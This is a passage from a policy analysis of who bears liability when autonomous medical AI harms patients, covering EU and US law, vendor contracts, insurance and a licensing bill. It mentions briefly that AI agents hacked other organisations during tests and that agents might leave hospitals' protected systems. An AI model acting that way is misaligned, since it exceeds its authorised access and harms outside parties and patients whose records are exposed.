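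The harm from a wrong diagnosis may look exactly like the effects of the disease. The man who lost his sight and the woman who bled were both already ill, and either might have suffered the same harm even if the software had made no mistake. They also may not know that software made the decision, and patients who don't suspect an error won't make a claim. Requiring clinics to tell patients about each autonomous decision would help a little.

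Even good data might not let a patient prove that the software caused an injury. Suppose a system renews blood thinners for a million patients. Based on past experience, we would expect 4,000 of them to have a major bleed within 90 days, but 4,400 do, and a careful study shows that the system's mistakes account for the extra 400. If nothing in the records distinguishes those 400 patients from the others, there is about a 9% chance that the software harmed any given one of the 4,400. None of them can show that it more likely than not did so, and under the usual standard of proof the insurer pays nobody.

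The insurer could instead pay each of them 9% of their losses. Courts rarely award damages that way, although some American states allow a version of it when a doctor's mistake reduces a patient's chance of recovery. Most of the money would go to people the software had not harmed, and those it had harmed would get far too little. But the system's owners would pay roughly the full cost of its mistakes, and the study would give the regulator grounds to suspend the system.

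## Europe's new product liability law

The European Union has made it easier for patients to sue the company behind the software, but it has not given them an insurer that pays first, as Britain has for victims of self-driving cars. A directive from October 2024 replaces product liability rules from 1985 and covers products that reach the market from December 9, 2026. Older products stay under the old rules. The text in EUR-Lex's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) includes a correction from May 2026 that moved the start date one day earlier.

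A directive binds governments, so each of the 27 member states has to write it into national law, and most have been slow. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with draft laws. The German parliament scheduled its vote for October 8 (Hausding, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026) and passed the law that week (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). So at least four countries have passed their laws, and perhaps a few more, since Slovakia and the Netherlands were close in the summer. In a country that misses the deadline, a patient generally can't use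 the directive against a private company, though she may have a claim against the state for the delay.

### Software as a product

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Lexaris, 2024) lists software as a product, which settles a question in Europe that American courts have not yet resolved. This applies whether a hospital installs the software or uses it over the internet. The directive's recitals, which explain its purpose and guide courts without binding them, treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can also sue the company that imported the product.

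A recital in the law says that information is not a product. A vendor might argue that a wrong X-ray report is only information, like a mistake in a medical e-book, but this argument seems weak because the same recital lists AI systems among the software that can cause damage when it runs.

Liability is strict, so a patient has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than the law requires or the public has a right to expect. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use the product and how any ability to keep learning affects it.

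Several defences that help American vendors are weak or missing under the new law. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a line in the manual about scanned letters would not by itself protect the maker of the prescription renewal software. Contracts cannot limit what the manufacturer owes an injured person, which would rule out a cap like Doctronic's $200. The manufacturer also owes the full amount even if a hospital's mistake contributed to the injury, although national law may let it recover some of the money from the hospital.

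The hardest question is what the public has a right to expect from a system that is sometimes wrong. Suppose it misses one tumour in 200, while radiologists miss one in 50. A court could find no defect because patients are safer with the software. It could also find a defect because people expect a certified system not to miss a tumour that is plain to see on an X-ray. The directive leaves this decision to judges, who have not yet heard such a case.

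### Getting the evidence

Once a patient presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets, but it can require the company to compile documents that do not yet exist and to present technical material in an understandable form. Americans are used to disclosure on this scale, such as the two million pages in the Cigna case. It is a big change in some European countries, and Belgium's government has acknowledged that the directive goes further than existing Belgian law, according to Reed Smith.

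The court must also presume some things in the patient's favour, unless the company proves otherwise:

| What the patient shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the harm | The product was defective |
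| The product was defective, and the injury is typical of that defect | The defect caused the injury |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

The last row matters most for AI. European courts often require a high degree of probability before they accept a fact, but under this rule the patient only has to show that the fact is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of the complexity that can make proof too difficult, and the patient can show that difficulty without explaining how the system works. This could help the patient whose blood thinner the software renewed for reasons nobody could reconstruct.

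It would not help everyone. In the example of 4,400 patients who bled after automated renewals, there was a 9% chance that the software had harmed any given patient, and no court would call that likely. The directive also doesn't define "likely" or "excessive", and Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have drafted a lower threshold for difficulty than the directive's. The directive generally forbids countries from being stricter or more lenient, so the EU's Court of Justice may eventually have to decide whether they can do that.

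### Updates, learning and the remaining defences

Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. This defence suits products that stay the same after sale better than software that changes every month. The new directive keeps the defence except when the defect comes from software or an update within the manufacturer's control, including changes that the system learns by itself. A manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply updates. It is also liable for failing to supply an update needed to keep the product safe, but not if the hospital received the update and never installed it.

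A product is not defective merely because a better version exists, so the law does not oblige a vendor to give every customer its best model. A vendor whose new model finds more tumours can leave some hospitals on the old one, provided the old one is still as safe as the public is entitled to expect. However, the existence of the new model might well influence a judge's view of whether the old one is safe enough.

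A manufacturer can also defend itself by proving that the law required the feature that made the product defective. This defence is much narrower than American preemption, because safety certification rarely requires the feature that causes a product to miss tumours.

The most debated defence frees a manufacturer from liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific knowledge accessible at the time. What the company knew is irrelevant. For software, "the time" includes the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product, so the defence gets weaker as researchers publish more about how such systems fail. It should rarely help a vendor whose system misses a recognisable type of tumour, because a large enough test would have revealed the problem, but it might help if no existing test could have found the failure. Member states may restrict the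 defence. Finland excludes it altogether, whereas Germany keeps it for almost all products.

The patient must sue within three years of when she knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and who was liable. She must also sue within ten years of the product going on the market, or 25 if the injury was slow to appear.

### The law that would have covered hospitals

The directive applies to manufacturers and others in the supply chain. It covers a hospital only in unusual cases, such as when the hospital builds its own AI, or retrains a vendor's model without the vendor's consent and changes it substantially. National law governs other claims against hospitals and clinicians. In the Nordic countries, patient insurance schemes pay for many avoidable injuries without proof of fault, while in many other countries the patient has to prove that somebody was careless.

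In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law for such claims, the AI Liability Directive. It would have left each country to decide what counts as fault but made fault-based claims easier to prove. Under a version that the Council of the EU circulated after the Commission revised the proposal in July 2024, a patient could have asked a court to order disclosure about a high-risk AI system even before suing, if the company had refused her request. If a defendant ignored a court order during the case, the court would have presumed that it had breached the relevant duty of care.

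The proposal would also have made causation easier to prove. Suppose a hospital uses a chest X-ray system on children, although the instructions limit it to adults, and the system misses a girl's pneumonia. Normally her parents would have to prove that the system got her X-ray wrong because she was a child. Under the proposal, they would instead have had to show that the hospital broke a rule meant to prevent such harm, and that this was reasonably likely to have affected the result. The court would then have presumed that the breach caused the error. The parents would still have had to prove that the missed diagnosis harmed her.

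The recitals excluded harm from a decision that a person made after assessing the AI's advice. The Commission reasoned that such a decision is no harder to trace than one made without AI. The law would therefore have made hospitals easier to sue mainly where they had removed human review, giving them a reason to keep it. It might also have encouraged nominal review, since a hospital could have claimed that a radiologist who clicked "approve" after two seconds had assessed the advice.

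The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". It formally withdrew the proposal that October, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). The announcement surprised people still working on the law. Parliament had opened a six-week consultation only eight days earlier, according to Inside Global Tech's *The Future of the AI Liability Directive* (2025). The announcement also came just after US Vice-President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation in Paris, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) points out that the proposal's prospects already looked poor before his speech.

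Axel Voss, the German conservative steering the proposal through Parliament, blamed industry lobbying for the withdrawal. He argued in IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* that the AI Act tries to prevent harm, whereas the AI Liability Directive would have dealt with harm that had already happened. The trade association CCIA Europe welcomed the withdrawal and wanted the EU to simplify its existing rules. Ani Nozadze, a compliance specialist, warned that companies might instead face differing national laws, which are expensive for small firms.

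Lobbying may have played a part, but there was also real disagreement about whether the proposed law was needed. In May 2025, Parliament's internal market committee called it "premature and unnecessary", according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The Commission, however, had proposed it partly to help businesses. EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)496* (2022) cites a survey in which 43% of companies planning to adopt AI named liability as the most relevant external obstacle.

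In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of Parliament called for a new liability law. The centre-right's Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Incidents in which AI agents hacked other organisations during tests have given the idea of a new law more support. A law written in response to them might focus on AI developers and do little for a patient suing a hospital.

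### Human oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main safety law for AI, classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside certification. The provider must design such a system so that people can understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, override it and stop it. The deployer, here the hospital, must follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

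These duties do not require human review of every case. Oversight has to suit the system's risks and degree of autonomy, so a hospital could argue that regular audits and an off switch are enough for a system that a regulator has certified to work alone.

The duties also do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to apply in August 2027, but a package of amendments known as the AI omnibus delayed them to August 2, 2028. For other high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, the duties apply from December 2, 2027. They generally do not apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly.

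Once the AI Act's requirements apply, a breach will help an injured patient more against the vendor than against the hospital. If the vendor left out an oversight feature or logging that the Act requires, and the requirement was meant to prevent this kind of injury, the court must presume that the product was defective. If the hospital assigned oversight to someone with no training, the product liability directive gives the patient no presumption against it. A national court may treat the hospital's breach as evidence of fault, but the patient would probably still have to prove that proper oversight would have prevented the injury. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have helped with part of that proof.

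### A tumour on a "normal" X-ray

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, reports some chest X-rays as normal without a radiologist. In 2022 it received European certification as a class IIb medical device, the second-highest risk class. It issues a report only when it classifies an X-ray as normal with high confidence, and leaves the rest to radiologists. Oxipit planned for hospitals to introduce the system in stages, first running it on old X-rays, then having radiologists check its reports, and only then letting it report without review.

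A Danish study led by Louis Plesner, published in *Radiology* in 2023, tested ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients. By the study's reference standard, 1,100 were abnormal. The system would have cleared 130 X-rays, of which 120 were normal and ten abnormal. Of the 617 X-rays with abnormalities that the researchers classed as critical, it would have cleared one, while the hospitals' radiologists had missed about 6%. The comparison slightly favors ChestLink, because it would also have passed most of the normal X-rays to a radiologist.

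Suppose a hospital in Vilnius installs a new version of Oxipit's X-ray system in January 2027. In March, a 60-year-old man with a cough has an X-ray. The system reports it as normal, and no radiologist looks at it. Fourteen months later, doctors diagnose advanced lung cancer, and a radiologist who goes back to the X-ray sees the tumour. The man dies, and his family sues Oxipit.

The company might argue that the 1985 rules apply, because it put ChestLink on the market in 2022. But the new law's recitals treat a substantially modified product as a new one from the date of the change, even if the change came in an update. Retraining the model would probably count as a substantial modification if it changed the risk of missing a tumour, but a new menu would not. The family's lawyer should therefore ask early for the version history, along with the system's confidence score for this X-ray, its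 test results for similar tumours, and reports of other misses.

The family then has to show a defect. If the documents show that the new version misses tumours behind the heart much more often than radiologists do, the family has a strong case. If this miss was one of only a few in a million X-rays, Oxipit can argue that the public has no right to expect better. The family could reply that the system was supposed to clear only the easy cases. If the way the model works makes a defect too difficult to prove, the family only has to show that one is likely.

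On causation, suppose 70 of 100 patients like him would survive if doctors treated the tumour in March, but only 20 would if treatment started fourteen months later. The delay then accounts for 50 of the 80 deaths in the later group, so there is about a 63% chance that the man would have lived with earlier treatment. A court could well call that likely, but it might fall short of the high probability that many courts demand, so the presumption could decide the case.

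Neither Oxipit's certificate nor any carelessness by the hospital would in itself be a defence. Oxipit is also unlikely to succeed in arguing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, because a radiologist could see the tumour.

The family's claim against the hospital would depend on Lithuanian law. If they had to prove fault, they would struggle, because the hospital used a certified system as its maker intended. They would have a better case if the hospital had skipped the test on its own old X-rays.

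### More testing, fewer reviewers

A vendor in Oxipit's position has strong reasons to test each update, keep good records and fix problems quickly. It cannot use its terms of service to pass liability to the patient or reduce what it owes her by blaming a radiologist. Poor records will make it harder to rebut a presumption that its product was defective.

The hospital's incentives are weaker. If it takes 100,000 chest X-rays a year and ChestLink clears them at the Danish rate, the system reports about 8,500 of them. Checking each of these for two minutes would take a radiologist about 280 hours. A careful radiologist would catch some of the missed tumours, but a careless one would expose the hospital to a claim it might not otherwise face. Without the radiologist, the hospital saves the 280 hours, and the family can still sue a solvent company.

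National law can still give hospitals a reason to keep a radiologist, if courts decide that a reasonable hospital would have kept one. That becomes less likely as more hospitals go without. The vendor may be more cautious than the hospital, since it can set the software to clear fewer X-rays and send the rest to a radiologist. This would lower the vendor's risk, but the product would save the hospital less time.

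## Contracts and insurance between hospitals and AI vendors

A hospital that loses a lawsuit may be able to recover some of the cost from the vendor or an insurer, depending on its contracts. In October 2026 Brian Anderson, the head of the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, described a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI laboratories over who will control AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and who will be responsible for them. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) reports Anderson's view that the health system is the liable party in most states today. Hospitals also worry that an agent could leave their protected systems and expose patients' records.

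Liability is hard to separate from control, which the hospital and the AI laboratory share. The hospital decides which records an agent can open and whether it can send orders to a pharmacy. The laboratory runs the model, usually on its own servers, and can change it. If an agent renews the wrong drug, each can argue that the error came from something the other controlled.

### What the laboratories offer

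The AI laboratories' published terms put most of the risk on the customer. A large health system may negotiate better terms, but it starts from these.

OpenAI sells a product called ChatGPT for Healthcare, but its *Service terms* (2026) state that OpenAI's services are "not intended" for diagnosing or treating illness. The terms say users of the healthcare product should always verify its information and should not rely "primarily or solely on the output" for decisions about a patient. They also make customers responsible for supervising agents and for the "actions they take". Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* quotes another rule, which bars tailored medical advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional".

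A clinic that lets such a model renew prescriptions without human review would probably break these terms and might then have to indemnify OpenAI. A May 2025 version of OpenAI's standard business agreement requires customers to indemnify OpenAI for claims related to use that violates the agreement, or to any application they have built on OpenAI's models. If the patient sued OpenAI over the clinic's renewal system, OpenAI could therefore ask the clinic to pay OpenAI's legal fees and the damages.

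Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* leave the customer to decide "where human review is appropriate". The customer must indemnify Anthropic for claims related to data the customer provides or to breaches of Anthropic's usage policy. When the customer is a clinic, that data includes patients' charts, so Anthropic's lawyers might argue that this clause covers a claim over a misread hospital letter. The argument could fail, because courts often read an indemnity narrowly when a company wants it to cover its own carelessness.

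In return, both laboratories indemnify their customers, with some exceptions, against intellectual property claims, such as a claim that a model's output infringes copyright. The indemnity does not cover claims that the output injured a patient.

Anthropic and OpenAI also cap their liability to the customer at roughly what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Anthropic's cap expressly applies to negligence and strict product liability, and OpenAI's has an exception for gross negligence. The caps also limit the customer's liability, but they don't cover the indemnities, so a clinic that owes an indemnity could have to pay an unlimited amount.

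AI laboratories have a reasonable argument for capping their liability. They charge the same for a general-purpose model whether the customer uses it to draft letters or to adjust insulin doses, and they may not know which. If they accepted unlimited liability for every use, they would have to charge customers who draft letters more to cover the risk from those who adjust insulin. But this argument better supports a separate medical contract, with a higher price and a higher cap, than the same cap for both uses.

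### A $2 million judgment

Suppose a hospital pays a vendor $150,000 a year for renewal software. The software ignores a clear instruction to stop a drug, and a patient wins $2 million from the hospital. The vendor was 70% to blame and the hospital 30%. This is how the bill might be divided under different contracts:

| What the contract provides | Vendor pays | Hospital pays |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing about liability | $1.4 million | $600,000 |
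| A cap of one year's fees | $150,000 | $1.85 million |
| Vendor indemnity for software errors, up to $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Hospital indemnity for all patients' claims | Nothing | $2 million |

The cap shifts $1.25 million of liability from the vendor to the hospital. The hospital might not recover even the $150,000, because contracts like these also exclude indirect losses, and the vendor could argue that a judgment owed to a patient is an indirect loss. Courts generally enforce such terms between businesses, but they are much less willing to enforce a waiver that a hospital imposes on its patients.

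If a contract caps what the vendor owes the hospital, the patient can still sue the vendor for the full amount because she did not sign that contract. The cap matters most when she sues only the hospital, which is often easier to sue.

A cap on total liability also weakens the vendor's incentive to prevent more injuries after the first. If the same fault harms ten of the hospital's patients and causes $20 million in losses, the vendor still owes the hospital only $150,000. The hospital has a strong incentive to prevent the other nine injuries, but because it can't repair the model, it can only switch the software off or pay someone to check its output.

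### Bargaining for something better

In 2024, Mello and Guha advised hospitals to negotiate their contracts with AI developers, because many developers were competing for their business. They suggested that developers pay for errors in a model's output and hospitals pay for poor deployment or misuse. The contract could also set a minimum level of insurance and specify how the hospital must monitor the system.

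That division is sensible, but the parties would still argue about some cases. If a clinic runs the software on records that include scanned letters it can't read, the vendor will call the problem misuse and the clinic will call it a software error. The contract should list the types of record the software can handle and require it to stop when given any other type.

Hospitals probably have less bargaining power over the few laboratories with the strongest models than over the start-ups that Mello and Guha had in mind. Many hospitals will deal with both, since a start-up often builds its product on a laboratory's model. The start-up might promise to indemnify the hospital for $2 million while its contract with the laboratory lets it recover only a year's fees. If the start-up has $500,000 in the bank and no insurance, the hospital could collect at most $500,000.

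Some vendors accept liability for their products, as the maker of LumineticsCore does for its eye test. An opinion article, KevinMD's *Clinical AI liability lands on you not the vendor* (2026), predicts that vendors offering "real indemnification" will do better with clinicians than those that disclaim everything. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association's new liability framework targets vendors' indemnification clauses.

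### Updates and logs

A hospital that tested a system in January needs to know if the vendor changes it in March. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI has to notify a customer only if an update "materially reduces" what the service can do. OpenAI might well decide that an update doesn't meet that standard if it improves most answers but makes the model slightly worse at detecting that a hospital has stopped a blood thinner. A hospital would want notice of every change to the model, time to rerun its own tests, and the right to stay on the old version until it finishes them.

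To show that the software caused an injury, the hospital also needs records of which version ran, what information it received, what it produced and whether anyone reviewed the output. Under the same agreement, OpenAI generally deletes a customer's content within 30 days after the contract ends. A patient might wait two years to sue, so a hospital that changes vendors should copy its logs first. Otherwise it may be unable to prove that the error was the vendor's, even if the contract makes the vendor pay for its errors.

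### Does malpractice insurance cover the software?

A doctor's malpractice policy typically covers claims over professional services that the doctor provided or should have provided. It should cover a claim over a bad prescription renewal that the doctor approved, but if no clinician saw the renewal, the insurer could argue that no insured person provided a service. A hospital's own policy is usually broader and is more likely to cover a claim that the hospital carelessly selected or monitored the software.

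The hospital and the vendor are likely to have other policies, but each may have a gap in the same place:

| Policy | What it usually covers | Why it might not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Malpractice | Injuries from professional care | No insured professional made the decision |
| General liability | Injuries from ordinary business activities | It often excludes professional services |
| Technology errors | Customers' financial losses from faulty software | It often excludes bodily injury |

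Whether a hospital's insurance covers harm caused by AI depends on the policy's wording. Many older policies do not mention AI, which insurers call "silent" cover. That can help the hospital, since courts tend to interpret ambiguous wording against the insurer that wrote it, but the hospital may have to sue its insurer to find out whether it is covered.

Insurers have started to remove ambiguity about AI coverage by drafting explicit exclusions. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley drew up a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management insurance, and it applies to almost any use of AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had sought regulators' permission to offer policies with AI exclusions,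 though AIG said it had no plans to use its own.

These exclusions were not aimed mainly at malpractice policies, so a hospital may keep its malpractice cover, which is its most important. What the exclusions reach will depend on how they define generative AI. A chatbot that renews prescriptions is clearly generative AI, but software that sorts retinal photographs into two groups arguably is not.

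The timing of an AI exclusion can matter because most malpractice policies cover claims made during the policy year, even if the care took place earlier. If an insurer adds an exclusion in 2027, a clinic could lose its cover for a 2026 prescription renewal by AI that harmed a patient who has not yet sued. Before it lets software act alone, a clinic should ask its insurer to confirm in writing that the policy covers the software's decisions, and check again each time it renews the policy.

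### Policies written for AI

Other insurers sell cover for AI. Munich Re has insured AI performance since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London that cover companies if they are sued over AI that works worse than expected. Doctronic says it has malpractice cover for its AI, and Anderson said this might be a sign that technology companies are accepting some shared liability.

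Whether an AI insurance policy covers a mistake depends on what triggers payment. Armilla's cover, as the company described it at launch, might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, but not for an ordinary mistake by a chatbot still performing at 95%. The patient's injury is the same in either case, so a clinic would need a policy that covers its liability for individual errors, including those within the expected error rate.

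The AMA wants laws that make AI companies carry adequate liability insurance, according to Bettelheim and Owens's *Docs' AI angst* (2026). Such laws would work only if insurers sold this coverage at a price vendors could afford.

### Paying less for better oversight

An insurer can reward human review by charging lower premiums. Suppose a group of clinics makes 200,000 automated renewals a year, and on average one of them causes a serious injury that costs $500,000. The insurer adds 30% for its own costs and charges $650,000. The clinics could have pharmacists check the riskiest 20,000 renewals at $10 each, for $200,000. If that prevents 60% of the injuries, the premium should fall by $390,000, saving the clinics $190,000 after they pay for the checks.

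An insurer that offers clinics a discount for human review should base it on how many errors the reviewers catch, not on whether a pharmacist's name appears on each renewal. It could ask how long each review takes, but a better test is to put fake prescription renewals with known errors into the queue and count how many the pharmacist catches. The system would have to stop the fakes before they reached a pharmacy. A clinic whose reviewers caught 80% of the errors would get most of the discount, while one that gave reviewers 18 seconds per case would probably get little. The discount would then reward clinics for catching errors, which a contract clause requiring the customer to "verify" output cannot do.

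To set the basic price, the insurer needs to know how many decisions the system makes, for which drugs and patients, how often it is wrong, and what the resulting claims cost. Mello and Guha list similar factors for hospitals to consider, including how likely it is that someone will notice an error before it does harm and that an injured patient will win compensation.

Serious injuries are rare, so an insurer needs a lot of data to price the risk. If a system has made 10,000 renewals without a serious injury, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000. At $500,000 an injury, that would cost an average of $150 per renewal. If the true rate is 1 in 200,000, the average cost is only $2.50. The insurer would need about 600,000 renewals without a serious injury to be fairly confident that the rate is that low, and a major update could make much of that evidence out of date.

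*CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* (Hughes, 2026) reports Anderson's view that the industry's biggest obstacle is a lack of proof that the tools work, rather than policy. Insurers need much the same proof, and random audits could provide some of it to them, as well as to a compensation fund.

### One update, many patients

Even an insurer with excellent data would have trouble insuring against a faulty update, because it could cause losses at many hospitals at once. Insurance works best when losses are independent, meaning that one customer's loss doesn't make losses for others more likely.

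Suppose an insurer covers 500 clinics, and each has a 1% chance of a $2 million claim in any year. The insurer expects five claims a year, costing a total of $10 million. If the claims are independent, it will see more than 12 in only about one year in 500, so $24 million will nearly always cover the claims.

Now suppose all 500 clinics use the same model, and the 1% is the chance that an update causes a $2 million claim at every clinic. The insurer still expects to pay $10 million a year. But in 99 years out of 100 it pays nothing, and in the other year it owes $1 billion, which it has to have available. If investors want 8% a year for putting that money at risk, the insurer needs about $80 million a year on top of the expected claims, or $180,000 from each clinic in total. With independent claims, the same calculation gives about $24,000 per clinic.

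A single software fault can disrupt many hospitals at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, whose software does not make medical decisions, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in 2025 that insurers could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous losses caused by one AI provider's mistake.

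An insurer can protect itself by limiting what it pays for any one event. With a limit of $50 million, each of the 500 clinics would get $100,000 towards its $2 million claim, less than the vendor's $150,000 cap. The insurer could also cover clinics that use different models, but this helps less if those models come from the same few laboratories.

Releasing updates gradually is more promising. If the vendor gives a new version to five clinics first and catches the fault there, the loss is $10 million instead of $1 billion. An insurer could make this a condition of cover. Gradual release should work well for an error that someone will notice within days, such as a tenfold overdose, but not for a missed cancer that nobody discovers for a year.

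Human review helps for a similar reason. Pharmacists make mistakes too, but 500 of them are unlikely to start making the same one at the same time, and the first to notice something odd can warn the rest. An insurer might therefore charge more for prescription renewals that nobody reviews, even if the software makes fewer mistakes than the pharmacists it replaced.

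## American proposals and statutes: license the AI, shield the doctor, or bar the autonomy defence

Legislatures can decide in advance who is liable, while contracts and insurance mostly decide who ends up paying once a court has found someone liable. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) found that many states introduced bills on harm caused by AI tools in the first half of 2026, but none had passed by mid-year. California had already passed AB 316 in 2025, which stops defendants from arguing that the AI acted on its own. A more ambitious proposal would license AI companies as health care providers, while the American Medical Association (AMA) wants laws that protect doctors.

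### A licence for the company

The licensing proposal comes from the Cicero Institute, a think tank in Austin, Texas, founded by the venture capitalist Joe Lonsdale. In August 2026 it published version 2.0 of a model bill, *The AI Clinical Services Act*. A state that passed it would license the company running a medical AI system as a new kind of health care provider. At the highest level of licence, the AI could diagnose, treat and prescribe without a human supervising each case, though it could not prescribe controlled substances. Companies would normally start with at least two years in a regulatory sandbox. To get a full licence, or to move from supervised to autonomous work, a company would have to show that its system performs at least as well as human clinicians.

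The institute argues that people will use medical AI whatever legislators do, and that it is safer inside the health system than outside it. It also points out that the doctor shortage is harming patients now, and that nurse practitioners also gained their role through supervised practice. These are reasonable arguments for letting some systems act alone. The institute also has investors in mind. Its memo on an earlier version, *Unleashing Clinical AI* (2026), promises them "legal certainty" and offers start-ups a way to avoid waiting years for federal device clearance.

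The Act's rule on duty is probably its most valuable part for an injured patient. If a licensed company's AI treats a particular patient and she reasonably relies on it, the company owes her a professional's duty of care. HeartWise escaped the negligence claim in Alabama partly because it was not a health care provider and had no duty to diagnose anyone. A licensed company could not use that argument. The Act also compares the AI's work with that of a reasonable human clinician in the same specialty. This test defines what the AI may do, but a court would probably apply it in a malpractice suit too. The woman with the bleeding ulcer could then compare the software's renewal with a careful pharmacist's, and would not have to persuade a judge that software can be careless.

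In exchange, she might lose her product liability claim. The Act treats clinical AI as a professional service, "rather than a federally regulated commercial device", and a company would quote those words against such a claim. The Act does not abolish product liability claims, but if a court accepted the company's argument, she would have to prove that the renewal fell below the standard of care. That should be easy if the system ignored a hospital's clear instruction, but much harder if experts disagree about the right treatment.

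A company that relied on its state licence and never sought FDA authorisation could hardly argue that federal device law preempts her claim. But it would risk trouble with the FDA, because a state cannot decide what counts as a device under federal law.

### What the patient could collect

Each applicant would need malpractice insurance comparable to a human specialist's, adjusted for how many patients the AI sees. The Act's example is $1 million per event and $3 million in total, which are common limits for a single doctor. The applicant would also have to post a bond of at least $50,000 for claims that insurance does not cover.

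While a company is in the sandbox, the Act caps non-economic damages, such as compensation for pain and suffering, at an amount each state would choose. It does not cap damages for medical bills or lost earnings. The cap applies only if the company has substantially complied with the Act and obtained the required consent, and it does not apply to gross negligence, recklessness or wilful misconduct.

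The cap would reduce awards most for retired patients, because they have little income to lose. Suppose a state caps damages for pain and suffering at $250,000. The woman with the ulcer is 71, and a jury values her losses at $200,000 in medical bills and $800,000 in pain and suffering. She collects $450,000. A 40-year-old with $800,000 in lost earnings and medical bills and $200,000 in pain and suffering collects the full $1 million. Older people also take more blood thinners, so the cap would protect a company renewing those drugs more than one treating acne in teenagers.

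Patients of a fully autonomous system in the sandbox must be told about the cap before treatment. The Act contains no such requirement for supervised systems, so their patients might not find out until they sue. It is also unclear how long a company can keep the cap. The Act sets a minimum length for the provisional licence but no obvious maximum. A company gets a full licence only if it applies for one, so a company content with its sandbox territory might delay applying.

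The sandbox might also admit the riskiest patients. A state may limit a new system to certain counties or a maximum number of patients, but the company may still treat any consenting patient whom a doctor certifies as high-need, including people with several chronic conditions and people who live where doctors are scarce. There is a good argument for including these patients because they have the most trouble getting care, but they are also the most likely to have a complicated record that the system misreads.

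### Records that expire before the claim

A patient needs evidence of how the software worked at the time to prove what went wrong. The Act requires a company to save an unalterable "Clinical Logic Snapshot" of every version it uses and keep it for two years. Each snapshot includes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the instructions given to it, so that state auditors could replay an individual patient's case.

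Two years is too short a time to keep the snapshots. Suppose a start-up releases a version in January 2027, the system wrongly renews a patient's blood thinner in June, and the start-up closes in December. The patient sues in May 2030, just within her state's three-year limit for malpractice claims. The Act requires the start-up to carry "tail" insurance, which pays claims that arrive after a policy ends, for the malpractice limit plus one year, so the cover lasts until December 2031. But the start-up could delete the snapshot in January 2029 if the two years run from the version's release, or in December 2029 if they run from the day it went out of use. The Act does not specify which. Its closure plan sends patients' data to a new custodian within 72 hours but does not mention the snapshots. If the snapshot were deleted, the insurer could still pay the patient, but she could not replay the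 decision.

A company that expects a lawsuit must normally preserve the evidence, but this helps only patients who complain early. A patient whose cancer the AI missed may not suspect anything for years.

The exemption for outside models is a bigger problem. A company does not have to keep components it cannot access, such as the general-purpose language models that many medical start-ups build on. An auditor could read the start-up's instructions to the model, but the model itself would be on the AI laboratory's servers, if the laboratory still had that version.

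Some exemption is hard to avoid, because a start-up can't store what a laboratory won't give it. But this one favours companies that rent a model nobody can inspect over those that build one an auditor can replay. A state could instead require the company to log each decision and keep the log for as long as the insurance lasts. It could also borrow from Europe's product liability directive and have courts presume a defect when a company fails to produce its records.

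### The company's reasons to drop review

The licensed company would gain most from dropping review. State health programmes would normally pay it a fixed sum per patient, or according to results. If it received $5 a month for each of 100,000 patients and spent $1 of that on review by doctors, dropping review would save it $100,000 a month. The threat of malpractice claims gives it a reason to keep review, but a weaker one while the cap applies.

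The Act requires a medical director for supervised and autonomous systems. The director is not liable for what the AI does merely because they hold the post. This sensibly avoids making the director a liability sink, while still allowing claims over the director's own wrongdoing. Because the director is responsible for safety procedures and quality checks, a patient could sue one who let the system renew blood thinners when it had no way to read hospital letters.

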